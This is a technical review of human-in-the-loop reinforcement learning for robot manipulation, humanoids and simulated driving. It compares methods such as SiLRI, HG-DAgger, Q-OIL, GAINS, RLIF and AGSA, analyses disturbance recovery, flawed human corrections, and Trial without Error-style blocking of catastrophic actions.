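The experiments covered eight tasks on two types of robot arm. Each method started with 20 demonstrations and trained for 40 to 65 minutes. The same operator trained every method on a given task. HG-DAgger, HIL-SERL and SiLRI used identical networks and settings. The fourth method, ConRFT, fine-tunes a large pretrained model that turns images and instructions into robot actions. It learns from reward and a fixed, fairly small amount of imitation.

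HG-DAgger did best in the first ten minutes and needed about as much intervention as the other methods, or less. This surprised Zhao and colleagues, because the HIL-SERL and ConRFT papers had reported the opposite. They attributed the difference to the larger workspace. Objects could move by up to 30 centimetres along each axis, compared with less than 10 in the earlier work, and the arm could rotate freely. A critic needs a lot of exploration to learn useful values in such a space, while a method that imitates the person can start from their actions.

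On Open Cabinet, SiLRI reached a success rate of about 90% after 15 minutes, and the other two reinforcement-learning methods took 10 to 20 minutes longer. Overall, Zhao and colleagues report that SiLRI reached 90% in at most half the time HIL-SERL took. The abstract of their later conference version, which covers nine tasks, also claims at least 50% faster learning.

HG-DAgger lost its early lead on the knot task. SiLRI held a 100% success rate after 60 minutes, while HG-DAgger fell to 40% as more poor corrections entered its data. HG-DAgger copies every correction, so later mistakes can spoil what it learned earlier. But training lasted only 65 minutes, so SiLRI held that rate for only about five minutes. A separate test gives better evidence, with SiLRI succeeding in all 15 trials and HG-DAgger in eight.

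Learning from reward also produced quicker movements. HG-DAgger's policies took about 20 more steps than SiLRI's to open the cabinet and 25 more to close the bin. SiLRI even beat the human demonstrations on closing the bin and inserting a USB plug.

These conditions put HIL-SERL at a disadvantage, since it had more time and a smaller workspace in its own paper. Zhao and colleagues say that limits on the workspace are crucial for training HIL-SERL and ConRFT efficiently. The result is good evidence that SiLRI learns faster in a large workspace with less than an hour of training, but the gap could be smaller under other conditions.

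### Recovery when someone moves the object

Besides the bin test described in the first section, Zhao and colleagues disturbed three other tasks. They moved the T-shaped block while the arm was pushing it, moved the knot just before the arm picked it up, and slid the spoon along the rim of its bowl. The arm still had to finish within the usual time limit. Each cell below gives the success rate without and then with a disturbance.

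| Task | HG-DAgger | HIL-SERL | ConRFT | SiLRI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Close Trashbin | 93% → 7% | 93% → 33% | 100% → 47% | 100% → 93% |
| Push-T | 53% → 27% | 27% → 20% | 47% → 27% | 67% → 47% |
| Hang Chinese Knot | 53% → 27% | 0% → 0% | 0% → 0% | 100% → 53% |
| Pick Spoon | 87% → 27% | 47% → 27% | 87% → 60% | 87% → 80% |
| Total successes out of 60 | 43 → 13 | 25 → 12 | 35 → 20 | 53 → 41 |

Each percentage comes from 15 trials, which is enough to distinguish 7% from 93%, but the difference between 7% and 33% on the bin could easily be luck. (The section on when robustness should come first explains what 15 trials can show.) The trials also appear to test only one trained policy per method and task, so another training run might give different results.

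SiLRI's success rate also dropped sharply on the knot task, from 100% to 53%. Zhao and colleagues explain that the arm usually moved above the knot in its new position but then failed to close the gripper. SiLRI trains the arm movements partly from reward, and these had adapted to the new position. The gripper is controlled by a separate network that learns only by copying the person, and it had not adapted. The spoon task appears to have used the same kind of gripper control, yet success there fell only from 87% to 80%.

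### Covariate shift and compounding errors

Zhao and colleagues attribute HG-DAgger's collapse on the bin task to overfitting to a limited set of states. The underlying problem is usually called covariate shift, or data mismatch by Kelly and colleagues, and occurs when a model's inputs in use differ from those it was trained on. It is worse in robotics than in tasks such as image labelling because, as *ASkDAgger* (2025) points out, a policy's earlier outputs influence the states it encounters later.

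A rough calculation shows how errors compound. Suppose a cloned policy makes a mistake on 1% of steps in familiar states, and an episode lasts 90 steps, the maximum for closing the bin. If each mistake affected only its own step, episodes would average 0.9 mistakes. Now suppose the first mistake takes the arm into unfamiliar states, where every later action is also wrong. About 60% of episodes then go off course, and the average rises to 31 mistakes. Doubling the episode length doubles the average to 1.8 if mistakes stay isolated, but more than triples it to 97 if they compound.

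DAgger and HG-DAgger reduce this problem because their corrections gradually expose the policy to states missing from the original demonstrations (*An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning*, 2025). With the bin undisturbed, HG-DAgger succeeded in 14 of 15 trials. But these corrections cover the states that follow the learner's own mistakes. Moving the bin puts the arm in an unfamiliar state even if the policy has made no mistake, and the data may contain no example of what to do next.

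Long takeovers weaken the remedy further, because the person's actions then determine which states the arm visits. *Policy-Calibrated DAgger* (2026) notes that long stretches of expert control can move the system far from the states the policy would visit, although methods that let the expert take over still tend to perform well in practice.

A learner with a reward can also learn from the steps it takes without human help. Suppose the gripper misses the lid, wanders for a while and then closes the lid. HG-DAgger discards the whole sequence because it contains no human action, but a critic can use it to learn which movements lead from a miss back to the lid. Those movements can also help after the bin is moved, since the arm is then in a similar position. This probably explains much of SiLRI's advantage over HG-DAgger, but HIL-SERL also has a critic and recovered in only 12 of 60 trials.

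### Does learning speed predict recovery?

The bin task gives the clearest comparison because all four methods succeeded in at least 14 of 15 undisturbed trials. HG-DAgger and SiLRI both learned quickly, but under disturbance HG-DAgger succeeded once and SiLRI 14 times, so early speed did not predict recovery.

HIL-SERL and ConRFT took longer than SiLRI to learn and recovered less often on every task, so slow learning did not produce recovery by itself either. There is no sign here that a slower method becomes more robust by exploring more.

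The comparison may still underestimate HIL-SERL. Zhao and colleagues gave the policies the gripper's absolute position, so HIL-SERL lost any help its usual relative coordinates give when objects are moved. It also trained for much less time than in the original experiments by Luo and colleagues. Its weak recovery here therefore doesn't contradict the recoveries they filmed.

Speed might improve robustness when training time is fixed. If one method first closes the bin reliably after 15 minutes and another after 35, a 40-minute session leaves the first with 25 minutes to practise from varied positions and the second with five. This could explain part of SiLRI's advantage over HIL-SERL. One could test this by giving each method the same amount of practice after it reaches 90%, then disturbing the policies. Zhao and colleagues compared the methods after equal training time, which is sensible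 when the budget is limited but can't show how much of the advantage comes from extra practice.

### Which parts of SiLRI help?

Zhao and colleagues also trained versions of SiLRI with parts missing, using the bin task:

- Without the reward term, performance was much worse, despite some successes after around ten minutes.
- Without the imitation term, the policy reached similar success, but about 13 minutes later.
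- With the multiplier fixed at 0.5, the arm could close the lid unaided after ten minutes, but its success rate declined later as more poor corrections entered the data.

The imitation term thus mainly saves time, while good final performance requires learning from reward. The decline with a fixed multiplier matches the worked example in the section on advice.

The average amount of imitation may matter less than where it happens. In the *OHP-RL* experiments, a varying weight that averaged close to 0.5 did much better than a fixed weight of 0.5. SiLRI offers less direct evidence, since its multiplier settled around 0.3 on Open Cabinet, which isn't far below 0.5.

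Nobody tested how these cut-down policies recover from disturbances. The version without imitation would be the most interesting to test. If it recovered as well as full SiLRI, imitation would help only with speed, but if it recovered badly, like HIL-SERL, copying the person in the right states would be part of what makes SiLRI robust.

### A skilled and an unskilled operator

To study human error, Zhao and colleagues had a skilled and an unskilled operator train SiLRI and HG-DAgger on the T-shaped block. SiLRI's success rate, averaged over the two operators, stayed around 74% between 50 and 60 minutes into training. HG-DAgger averaged 63% at 60 minutes, but the lower end of its confidence interval fell as low as 40%.

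One would expect this if SiLRI depends less on good corrections. But each operator trained each method only once, so a difference between two runs could come from the operator's skill or from ordinary variation in training. The experiment also measured success without disturbances, so it can't rule out that a clumsy operator might help recovery by leading the arm into more varied states.

### When the operator should not intervene

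Zhao and colleagues found that intervening at every small mistake slowed training, because the policy became too reliant on help. They wrote a procedure for their operators:

1. Take over completely for the first three to five episodes and finish the task each time.
2. When the arm later goes badly off course, leave it alone until the episode runs out of time.
3. If it goes badly off course twice in the same place, step in earlier in the next episode, at the point where the deviation begins.
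4. After five failed episodes in a row, demonstrate the whole task again.

Drivers in the Hug-DRL and PVP experiments were meant to prevent crashes, but here the operator deliberately lets the arm fail within set safety boundaries. A failed episode takes time, but it gives the critic evidence about which actions don't work. The timing of interventions mattered most for HIL-SERL and ConRFT. Zhao and colleagues treat the procedure as a guideline because, they admit, operators can't follow it strictly.

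The procedure may have made HG-DAgger less robust. Operators following it do not rescue an arm the first time it goes far off course, and they step in early if this keeps happening. The corrections therefore cluster near the normal path, and HG-DAgger can learn only from what the human does. If operators deliberately let the arm drift and then steered it back, HG-DAgger would have more examples of recovery. This could narrow its gap with SiLRI but would probably require more human work.

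### Evidence from other experiments

*OHP-RL* independently tests SiLRI's final performance on three new tasks, without human help. SiLRI beat HG-DAgger by 100% to 64% on pressing a bell, 46% to 26% on pushing a ball and 66% to 12% on moving a sandbag. It also beat HIL-SERL on all three, though only by two percentage points on the bell. When the operator's corrections only steered the arm away from danger, SiLRI's training became unstable. Success stayed low for a long time, rose sharply and then fell again. The BEE team, however, reported that SiLRI was not competitive on the tasks where they tried it. None of these experiments included a disturbance test.

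*GAINS* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up from the same institute as SiLRI, tested how well simulated robots recovered from disturbances lasting 2 to 10 steps, with 100 trials per method on each task. During training, people decided when to intervene, and trained programs supplied the corrections. One of the methods, AWAC, copies past actions and gives more weight to those that the critic rates highly. It learned faster than the other established methods on the two easier tasks and recovered well there, but it recovered much worse than GAINS on the two harder tasks.

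This suggests that imitation can give both speed and recovery when a task is simple and the corrections are reliable. AWAC's failures on the harder tasks are more difficult to interpret because it had not learned those tasks well. A policy that usually fails without a disturbance will usually fail with one too, whatever its ability to recover. On a box-arranging task, AWAC succeeded in about 31% of undisturbed trials (if the published differences are percentage points), compared with 94% for GAINS.

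Zhang and colleagues did not include SiLRI or HG-DAgger, so SiLRI's scored recoveries still come from one research group.

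## Learning from flawed human corrections

The SiLRI experiments compared a skilled operator with an unskilled one but did not measure the quality of individual corrections. *Q-OIL* did, and found that a person's action was often no better than the robot action it replaced. HG-DAgger still copies such actions. Several newer methods instead treat a takeover as evidence about the robot's behaviour, which can be useful even when the correction is poor. They usually reach higher success rates than copying, and often do so sooner. But much of the evidence comes from simulated supervisors, and most of these methods have not been scored on recovery from disturbances.

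### How good are the corrections?

The study's eight participants each supervised a simulated robot arm on three picking and assembly tasks while it trained with HIL-SERL. The 24 training runs produced about 200,000 environment steps, and participants controlled the arm for about 40,000 of them. For each task, *Q-OIL* also trained a reference policy and critic to near-optimal performance. This critic rated the human action above the robot's in 51.8% to 69.9% of corrections, apparently depending on the participant.

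The comparison is limited because the critic estimates what happens if the robot takes one action and then behaves almost perfectly. For example, a person might back the arm off two centimetres to realign a peg that has jammed against the rim of its hole. If the reference policy could wiggle the peg straight in, its critic will rate backing off as a mistake, even though it may be the best move for a half-trained robot.

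The differences in value are also small. With a discount factor of 0.99 and a single reward at the end, wasting one step lowers an action's value by about 1%. A trained critic can easily be wrong by more than that, especially in states the reference policy seldom visits. Random errors pull the measured share of better human actions towards 50%. If the human action were truly better 80% of the time and the critic ranked 70% of pairs correctly, the measured share would be 0.8 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 62%. The figures are good evidence that many corrections are suboptimal, but they can't establish how often people were right.

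A comparison between two kinds of human data is more convincing. The team converted Q-values into expected steps to the goal. On average, a corrective action led to 3.16 times as many steps as the best action, and an action from a full demonstration led to 1.91 times as many. Corrections were worse than demonstrations for every participant, which makes sense because corrections start from awkward positions. But the ratios are hard to believe. A small movement that the arm can undo adds about two steps, so it can hardly triple the distance to the goal unless the goal is very close or the arm drops something.

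Over their full length, 83% of takeovers made slower progress than the reference policy would have, and 30% left the robot further from its goal. A better test would restart the simulator from the moment of each takeover, let the robot continue alone, and compare its success rate with and without the correction.

Good corrections can also conflict with each other. The final policies' actions often differed from the person's in the same states, perhaps because a person grasped an object from the left while the policy had learned to grasp it from the right. Both grasps work, but a policy that averages them may miss the object.

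### When people take over

People tended to intervene when progress stalled. The reference critic rated the robot's individual actions about equally whether or not a person took over, but the estimated value had usually levelled off or fallen before a takeover. This is another reason to be careful with the range of 51.8% to 69.9%. When a robot dithers, each movement can look acceptable, so a step-by-step comparison misses why the person stepped in.

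Stalling only partly explains when people intervene. The *Q-OIL* team built a simulated supervisor that is more likely to intervene after the estimated value has dropped by a set amount over nine steps. On held-out human data, it caught 61% of the interventions, but 17.5% of the steps it flagged were actual interventions. Random flagging at the human rate scored 8.4% on both measures. The fitted threshold was a clear drop in value (0.158), so the model responds more to setbacks than to plateaus.

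The same person's timing varies too. Zhang and colleagues showed two operators 100 videos of robot failures, five times each, and asked them to mark when they would intervene. More than half of the marks differed by over ten frames, or a third of a second. For one operator, 13% differed by more than 3.3 seconds, during which a robot running at ten steps a second takes 33 actions. Supervising a live robot is different from watching a recording, but supervisors also get tired, so their timing may be no more consistent.

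### RLIF: penalising what led to the takeover

Noticing a mistake is often easier than correcting it well. A safety driver may slam on the brakes just before a crash, and a car that copies this learns to brake late and hard when it should learn to avoid the situation. *RLIF* (Luo, Dong and colleagues, 2023) therefore uses the takeover itself as the reward signal, with no task reward. The step just before a takeover gets −1, every other step gets 0, and an off-policy learner trains on all the data. If the policy keeps heading for the same takeover, the critic also passes the penalty back to earlier steps.

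Luo and colleagues tested RLIF on simulated walking and hand-control tasks, and on a real robot with a person intervening. Some simulated supervisors intervened at random. Others intervened with a probability of about 0.95 when a reference critic rated the expert's action sufficiently above the learner's. The expert supplying the corrections could be poor even if that critic was good. On average, RLIF performed two to three times as well as the best variant of DAgger, and its lead grew as the experts got worse.

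RLIF works only if people intervene more often when the robot behaves badly. Suppose an arm is inserting a USB plug with a gripper that hides the socket from the operator. If the arm stops a millimetre short, the plug looks fully inserted, so the operator never intervenes and the return is 0. If the arm pushes the plug all the way in, it wobbles visibly, and the operator takes over in 30% of attempts, for an expected return of about −0.3. RLIF will learn to stop short. More training with the same operator won't help, because the extra data will only confirm the critic's higher value for stopping short. A reward for electrical contact would expose the mistake.

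In the GAINS experiments, RLIF performed poorly at inserting a real USB plug. Zhang and colleagues suspect that hidden contacts and the need for precision made interventions late or inaccurate. They had also given RLIF a success reward, so even a task reward may not fully make up for badly timed interventions. On a simulated cabinet task, the original RLIF, which has no success reward, kept up for about 3,000 steps and then got rapidly worse. Zhang and colleagues explain that it had learned mainly to avoid interventions rather than to open the cabinet.

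### Q-OIL: rewarding the correction without rewarding the mistake

Q-OIL adds a small bonus to human actions, so the policy is more likely to explore near them. It trains two critics. The task critic's target is the usual one,

$$y_{\text{task}} = r + \gamma\,Q_{\text{task}}(s',a'),$$

and the optimistic critic's target adds the bonus b:

$$y_{\text{opt}} = r + b\,I + \gamma\,Q_{\text{task}}(s',a'),$$

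where I is 1 if the person chose the action and 0 otherwise. The policy seeks actions that the optimistic critic rates highly, with a small imitation term. Both targets take the value of the next state from the task critic, which never receives a bonus.

Suppose that a careful move has a value of 0.60 and a clumsy one that provokes a takeover has a value of 0.40. Let the bonus be 0.5 and the discount factor 0.99. With a single critic, the person's first action after the takeover gains 0.5. Once the policy would choose that action too, the update for the clumsy move wrongly adds 0.99 × 0.5 = 0.495. This raises the clumsy move's value to 0.895, above the careful move's 0.60, so the policy learns to prefer it. PVP's developers saw a similar failure when they rewarded a learner for every step under human control. With two critics, the clumsy move's value stays at 0.40, and the person's action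 keeps its bonus.

*Q-OIL* tested this with a simulated supervisor and bonuses from 0.01 to 0.5. With only one critic, success fell as the bonus grew, but with two it hardly changed. The default bonus was 0.025, so the worked example uses an extreme setting.

The team argues that the bonus fades by itself as interventions become rarer. This holds for a very long run, but less so for a short one. If a person controls 2,000 of the 10,000 steps in a session, one in five stored steps still carries a bonus at the end.

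In the main test with real people, four participants each supervised two simulated tasks with six methods, for a total of 48 runs. The methods were Q-OIL with and without its imitation term, the same learner without a bonus, HG-DAgger, HIL-SERL and RLIF. Training lasted 8,000 environment steps on one task and 12,000 on the other. Q-OIL had the highest success rate and needed the fewest interventions, while HIL-SERL and RLIF failed to learn in that time. HIL-SERL's own memory-card task took 32,000 steps, so these results are better evidence of early learning speed than of final performance.

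On three tasks with a real robot arm, Q-OIL's success rates were 10% to 50% higher than those of its competitors, with almost 30% less human effort. Two further tasks used a pair of arms and a large pretrained policy:

| | Without bonus | Q-OIL |
|---|---|---|
| Bottle into a backpack's side pocket: success | 0% | 50% |
| Intervention ratio in training | 25.2% | 18.1% |
| Pouring coffee beans: success | 30% | 70% |
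| Intervention ratio in training | 23.8% | 10.7% |

The comparison isolates the effect of the bonus fairly well. The bottle result, from 30 trials per policy, is unlikely to be due to chance in testing. The coffee result comes from ten trials per policy, and equally good policies would produce a gap that large nearly a fifth of the time.

The team also simulated correctors at four skill levels. With perfect corrections, most methods did well, and HG-DAgger was competitive. Q-OIL's lead was largest with the weakest correctors, though its own success also depended on their quality. This supports discounting poor corrections, though discounting good ones can waste information. *OHP-RL* makes the related objection that partly imitating corrections weakens their influence on the policy.

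### GAINS: choosing by the lower tail

GAINS estimates a range of possible returns for each action, rather than just the average as an ordinary critic does, because the same action may lead to success on one occasion and a takeover on another. It gives a reward of 10 for success and −1 for a safety violation or the step before a takeover. Two critics each predict 25 levels of return for every action, from low to high. When GAINS calculates targets, it drops the two highest of these 50 predictions to limit overestimation. During training, it samples several actions from the policy and executes the one whose lower predicted returns have the highest average.

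In an invented example, a fast push returns 8 with probability 0.6 and −1 with probability 0.4, while a slow push always returns 3.5. The fast push has the better average, 4.4, but the worst half of its outcomes averages only 0.8, so GAINS chooses the slow push. If GAINS used the worst 90% of outcomes instead, the fast push would average 4.0 and GAINS would choose it.

The cut-off affects learning speed. Zhang and colleagues mostly got good results when they counted between the worst 50% and the worst 70% of outcomes. Counting only the worst 10% slowed learning on a cube-picking task, where success after 4,000 training steps was 10% lower than with the worst 70%. Counting the worst 90% also worked badly, because large success rewards hid the penalties. On a box-arranging task, removing the cautious choice lowered success by 13.4% and added 28 safety violations on average.

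Besides AWAC, Zhang and colleagues compared GAINS with RLIF, HIL-SERL and Sirius (the imitation method from *Robot Learning on the Job*). On the box task, GAINS reached 94%, compared with 50% for RLIF, 27% for HIL-SERL and 19% for Sirius, if the published gaps are again read as percentage points. GAINS also had the lowest intervention ratio late in training. On two real tasks, picking up a spoon and inserting a USB plug, it passed 90% success in 35 to 60 minutes and completed the tasks faster than the human demonstrations.

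It is less clear that GAINS does better because it copes with inconsistently timed takeovers. The spread of returns reflects the policy's own randomness as well as the inconsistent timing, and the critic doesn't separate the two. Zhang and colleagues did not vary how inconsistent the timing was. They could test the explanation in a simulator by deliberately delaying some takeovers and checking whether GAINS's lead grows.

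In simulation, the corrections came from trained programs. For the box task and a rope-straightening task, Zhang and colleagues had trained those programs with GAINS itself. Corrections from a similar policy may also have favored GAINS on these two tasks, where its lead was clearest. The real-robot results don't have this problem, because people supplied the corrections.

### ROVE: hesitation on a humanoid robot

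Flawed corrections are a bigger problem on a humanoid robot with dexterous hands. In *ROVE* (2026), from XPENG Robotics, an operator wearing motion-capture equipment must match the robot's posture before taking over. Even skilled operators then often hesitate or pull a hand back while they adapt. ROVE treats this adaptation stage separately from the recovery that follows.

ROVE gives each step a penalty of 1, a failed episode a penalty of 500, and an intervention another 500 at the end of the adaptation stage. The intervention penalty therefore lowers the critic's value estimates for both the robot's mistake and the hesitation, but not for the recovery. The critic also weights good outcomes at 0.7 and bad ones at 0.3. If half the recordings from a state finish in 50 steps and half in 350, an ordinary average would value the state at −200, while ROVE's critic values it at −140. The policy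 then learns to prefer stretches of behaviour that the critic rates as unusually helpful.

ROVE's critic favours high outcomes, whereas GAINS favours actions with fewer bad outcomes. The two can be compatible because ROVE learns from recordings in which clumsy operators make a state look worse than it is, while GAINS has to choose actions on a robot that may break something. But ROVE's critic can overvalue a decision that turned out well by luck.

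The team compared ROVE with HG-DAgger, with a method that copies only the better-rated stretches, and with RECAP, which labels all human actions after the adaptation stage as good. ROVE had the highest average success rate. Training on the extra corrections with HG-DAgger made the robot do worse on both tasks than training on demonstrations alone, and the robot often hesitated like its operators.

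Over three rounds of data collection, ROVE's success rate rose from 45% to 80% at erasing a whiteboard and from 56.7% to 86.7% at putting bread in a toaster. The rounds added 232 episodes for the whiteboard task and 270 for the toaster task. In episodes that included interventions, people were in control 25.5% of the time for the whiteboard and 4.5% for the toaster. The paper gives no training time that can be compared with those of HIL-SERL or GAINS. Human effort also included over 200 demonstrations and 180 videos of people per task, plus a supervisor who watched for failures while the operator stood by.

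The evidence for placing the penalty after the adaptation stage is weaker than it looks. *ROVE* reports that success at erasing fell from 80% to 50% when the penalty came at the start of the takeover. However, that version also made the critic look further ahead, which alone lowered success to 65%. The remaining drop, from 13 successes in 20 trials to 10, could easily be due to chance.

### Novice drivers with delayed controls

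A program can also decide when a person takes over. *Policy Optimization under Imperfect Human Interactions with Agent-Gated Shared Autonomy* (Xue, An and Yan, ICLR 2025) describes AGSA, which trains a second network, the gate, to make this decision. After controlling the agent for a few steps, the person judges whether the takeover was necessary and whether it went better than the previous one, and the gate learns from these answers. As in RLIF, the learner gets a reward of −1 for the step before each takeover, but it doesn't train on the person's actions.

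College students with little or no experience of the MetaDrive driving simulator tested the system. Xue and colleagues made the task harder by adding random control delays and speed changes. Each method in the table trained three times, for 20,000 environment steps per run. The trained cars then drove alone on new maps with new traffic. Safety cost counts collisions and departures from the road.

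| Method | Steps needing a person | Safety cost in training | Success on new roads | Safety cost per test episode |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PVP | 20,000 | 64 | 17% | 6.05 |
| RLIF | 20,000 | 63 | 19% | 3.90 |
| AGSA | 7,900 | 51 | 40% | 5.78 |

AGSA succeeded about twice as often with 60% fewer steps of human attention, although the step count probably leaves out the time people spent answering questions. The students also found it less stressful. But it had more collisions and road departures per test episode than RLIF, partly because its cars drove further.

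PVP's 17% is far below the 85.7% that licensed drivers achieved with it in the same simulator. Those drivers had twice as many steps and no added delays, so inexperience isn't the only explanation for the gap. Still, a method that labels every human action as good is likely to perform worse when the controls lag.

AGSA relies on people to judge takeovers accurately afterwards, even if they drove badly. That seems reasonable when they have time to think, though a person with a blind spot may still approve the wrong takeover. The paper's simulated walking tests used true rewards or value estimates in place of human judgements, so they don't show what happens when people judge badly.

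A second ICLR paper, *Reinforcement Learning from Imperfect Corrective Actions and Proxy Rewards* (Jiang et al., 2025), combines flawed corrections with a flawed reward so that each can compensate for the other's errors. Jiang et al. report faster learning than existing methods on Atari games and simulated highway driving.

### Can simulated supervisors replace people?

Training with real people is slow, so most of these experiments used programs for at least part of the supervision.

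| Experiment | Who chose the timing | Who supplied the corrections |
|---|---|---|
| RLIF, simulation | A program | Programs of varying skill |
| Q-OIL, longer simulations | A program fitted to human timing | Half-trained policies |
| Q-OIL, 48 runs and real robots | People | People |
| GAINS, simulation | People | Trained programs |
| GAINS, real robots | People | People |
| ROVE | People | People |
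| AGSA, walking tasks | A learned gate | Programs at three levels of skill |
| AGSA, driving | A learned gate | Novice drivers |

The choice of simulated supervisor can change which method looks best. *Q-OIL* ranked its six methods under three simulated supervisors. HIL-SERL did better when the supervisor intervened at random, while HG-DAgger did better with one that responded to individual bad actions, similar to the supervisor used to develop RLIF. Only the supervisor that responded to stalled progress reproduced the full ranking obtained with real people.

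A random ordering would match all six places only one time in 720. But the human ranking is based on eight runs per method and two tasks, so another group of people might have ranked the methods differently. The team also fitted the supervisor to similar data from the same kind of arm, so it may not predict how people supervise a car or a humanoid.

RLIF's performance can depend heavily on how a simulated supervisor times its interventions. In walking tests by Xue and colleagues, RLIF averaged 92 points on one simulated body and 16 on another, on a scale where 100 is expert performance. They think that timing interventions by estimated values gives RLIF extra information about the true reward, and that RLIF fails when those estimates are inaccurate. People have no such estimates to consult, so RLIF's results with simulated supervisors are weak evidence of how it would perform with people.

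### Recovery after flawed training

A training method that copes with human error doesn't necessarily produce a policy that recovers when someone bumps the robot. The Q-OIL and ROVE experiments included no such disturbances. The AGSA experiments tested changed conditions by using new maps and traffic.

Only the GAINS paper reports scores for a disturbance test. Zhang and colleagues added noise to the robot's actions, pulled its gripper away from a cabinet handle or exaggerated its movements. GAINS recovered in 80.3% of trials on average. It led the other methods by 11% to 43%, with the largest lead over HIL-SERL.

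But the corrections behind this result were good. The programs that supplied them had practised with noise in their own actions, so they knew how to recover from disturbances much like those in the test. Real operators may not demonstrate recovery nearly as well. The result is evidence that a policy can learn to recover despite inconsistent timing, but it doesn't show whether a policy can learn from poor corrections.

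A simulator could test the effects of corrector skill and robustness together by training policies with correctors from each of Q-OIL's four skill levels and then disturbing the finished policies. Poor correctors might give the policy fewer good recoveries to learn from, or they might help by leading the robot into a wider variety of difficult situations. If worse correctors reduced recovery much more than undisturbed success, an ordinary success rate would not show most of the damage.

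## Blocking dangerous actions during training

A person can intervene to prevent damage while a robot trains, as well as to help it learn sooner or better. Blocking dangerous actions works well when the danger is easy to recognise, and it doesn't seem to slow learning. But the policy may come to depend on the protection. In a 2025 navigation experiment that used an automatic filter instead of a person, the success rate fell from 98.8% to 38.7% when the researchers switched the filter off.

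### The blocking scheme

Saunders, Sastry and colleagues (2017) asked in *Trial without Error* whether a learner could master a task without causing a single catastrophe. They define a catastrophe as anything the overseer finds unacceptable even at the start of training. For a car that is still learning to drive, hitting a pedestrian is a catastrophe, but driving too slowly is tolerable. Reinforcement learning alone can't avoid all catastrophes, because the learner finds out that an action is bad by trying it or something similar.

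Their scheme works like this:

1. At every step, the person sees the current state and the action that the learner proposes, before anything happens.
2. If the action would be catastrophic, the person vetoes it and substitutes a safe one.
3. The learner receives a penalty in place of the reward for that step.
4. The system stores each state and proposed action, with a label for whether the person blocked it.
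5. After a few hours, a classifier called the Blocker trains on these labels to imitate the person's vetoes.
6. The Blocker takes over from the person and never stops watching.

A missed catastrophe is much worse than a needless veto, so Saunders and colleagues set the Blocker to veto actions even when its confidence that they were catastrophic was fairly low. They could relax this setting if it kept the learner from progressing.

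### Results on three Atari games

They tested the scheme on three Atari video games. Nothing in these games is truly catastrophic, so they chose certain outcomes to forbid. Two of the researchers oversaw the training themselves for about four and a half hours per game, with the game slowed down so that they could keep up. The Blocker then supervised another 12 to 24 hours of training at normal speed.

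| Game | Catastrophe | No oversight | With blocking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | Moving the paddle close to the bottom of the screen | Over 10,000 | 0 |
| Space Invaders | Shooting one's own defensive barriers | Over 10,000 | 0 |
| Road Runner | Losing a life on the first level | Over 10,000, or 0.005 per frame | 0.0001 per frame |

The Blocker was unreliable when the catastrophes were more complex, as in Road Runner.

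Saunders and colleagues also trained a learner that was penalized for catastrophic actions but, after an initial period in which a person blocked them, was free to carry them out. It caused far fewer catastrophes than a learner without oversight, but its catastrophe rate did not seem to be approaching zero in any of the games. The learner with continued blocking improved faster and earned much more reward, and there was no sign that replacing its actions made the games harder to learn. However, the learner it was compared with kept incurring large penalties, so the result doesn't show that blocking speeds up ordinary learning.

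The Pong Blocker also stopped every catastrophe by agents with different networks, by one with a different algorithm, and by one that had earlier been rewarded for entering the forbidden zone. A few hours of human work could therefore protect many training runs.

The tests were easy in that all the chosen catastrophes could be avoided at the last moment, so the overseer needed no skill at the game. On a real road, a crash may be inevitable several seconds before it happens, and a person who blocks only the final action would then be too late.

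### Forgetting what is dangerous

The learner with penalties alone kept causing catastrophes, even though the penalty in Pong and Road Runner was larger than all the reward available in an episode. To find out why, Saunders and colleagues counted how often the Pong learner protected by blocking still attempted a catastrophe after it had mastered the game. These attempts also show what would have happened with the blocking switched off.

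| Attempted catastrophes per episode | Still learning | Learning switched off |
|---|---|---|
| Policy picks actions at random, by their probabilities | 0.012 | 0.003 |
| Policy always picks its most probable action | 0.079 | 0 |

The usual set-up, at the top left, produced about one attempt every 83 episodes. Removing the randomness didn't help while the network was still learning, but switching off learning did. Saunders and colleagues attribute this to catastrophic forgetting. Once the learner avoids the forbidden zone, its new data contain no examples of entry. Updates about other situations then gradually change what the network does near the zone, until it tries to enter again. Even in a learner that played well, the probability of the forbidden action kept drifting between one in a billion and three in ten.

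This is a reason to freeze a policy before human supervision ends. The Pong learner was also on-policy, so it discarded old data. Systems such as HIL-SERL keep human corrections in a buffer throughout training, which should slow the forgetting, though a correction shows the right action, not the consequences of the wrong one.

### How much human time it takes

The time a person must spend overseeing is

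$$C = t \times \rho \times N,$$

where t is the time needed to judge one observation, N is the number of catastrophe examples that the Blocker needs, and ρ is the number of observations the person has to watch for each example. For Pong, these were 0.8 seconds, 120 examples and 166 observations per example, which gives 4.4 hours.

Examples take much longer to collect as the learner improves. After about 200,000 frames the Pong learner had mostly stopped attempting catastrophes, and ρ rose to around 100,000. If the learner had been this careful from the start, a person would have needed about 110 days without a break to collect 120 examples, or more than 300 eight-hour working days. Saunders and colleagues also considered Montezuma's Revenge, where the player can fall off ledges in many different rooms. Learners at the time might have needed 100 million frames to reach all the rooms, and watching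 that many would take a person at least a year.

The later conference version, *Trial without Error* (Saunders, Sastry and colleagues, 2018), estimates how much labour the Blocker saved. In Space Invaders, labelling about 40,000 frames took four hours, and supervising all 5 million training frames would have taken an estimated 125 hours. At the same labelling rate, 5 million frames would take 500 hours. The published figure is consistent with that rate if the person judged one action for every four game frames, which matches the learner's settings.

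As one remedy, Saunders and colleagues suggest starting with a learner that seeks out catastrophes, so that the person sees many of them early. They also suggest calling the person only when the learner nears danger or enters an unfamiliar situation, but the program that decides when to call must never miss a new kind of catastrophe.

### A route that is safe only with a supervisor

A policy can get through training with no catastrophes and still not have learned to be safe. Suppose a delivery robot can take a short route along a ledge for a reward of 10, or a long route over open ground for a reward of 8. It slips on the ledge one time in ten, and if nobody catches it, it receives −100 instead of 10.

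While a person is there to catch every slip, the short route is worth 10. Without the person, it is worth

$$0.9 \times 10 - 0.1 \times 100 = -1.$$

While a person protects it, the robot correctly learns to take the short route, and its training record is perfect. When the person leaves, the robot's average return drops from 10 to −1, although the long route would still have returned 8. More training with the same person doesn't help, because the short route's true value is 10 while the person is there.

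The robot could also become safe by slipping less. If it slips with probability p, the short route is worth 10 − 110p without the person, which is more than 8 once p is below about 1.8%. But if the robot isn't penalized when the person catches it, it has no incentive to slip less either.

### What the learner records after a catch

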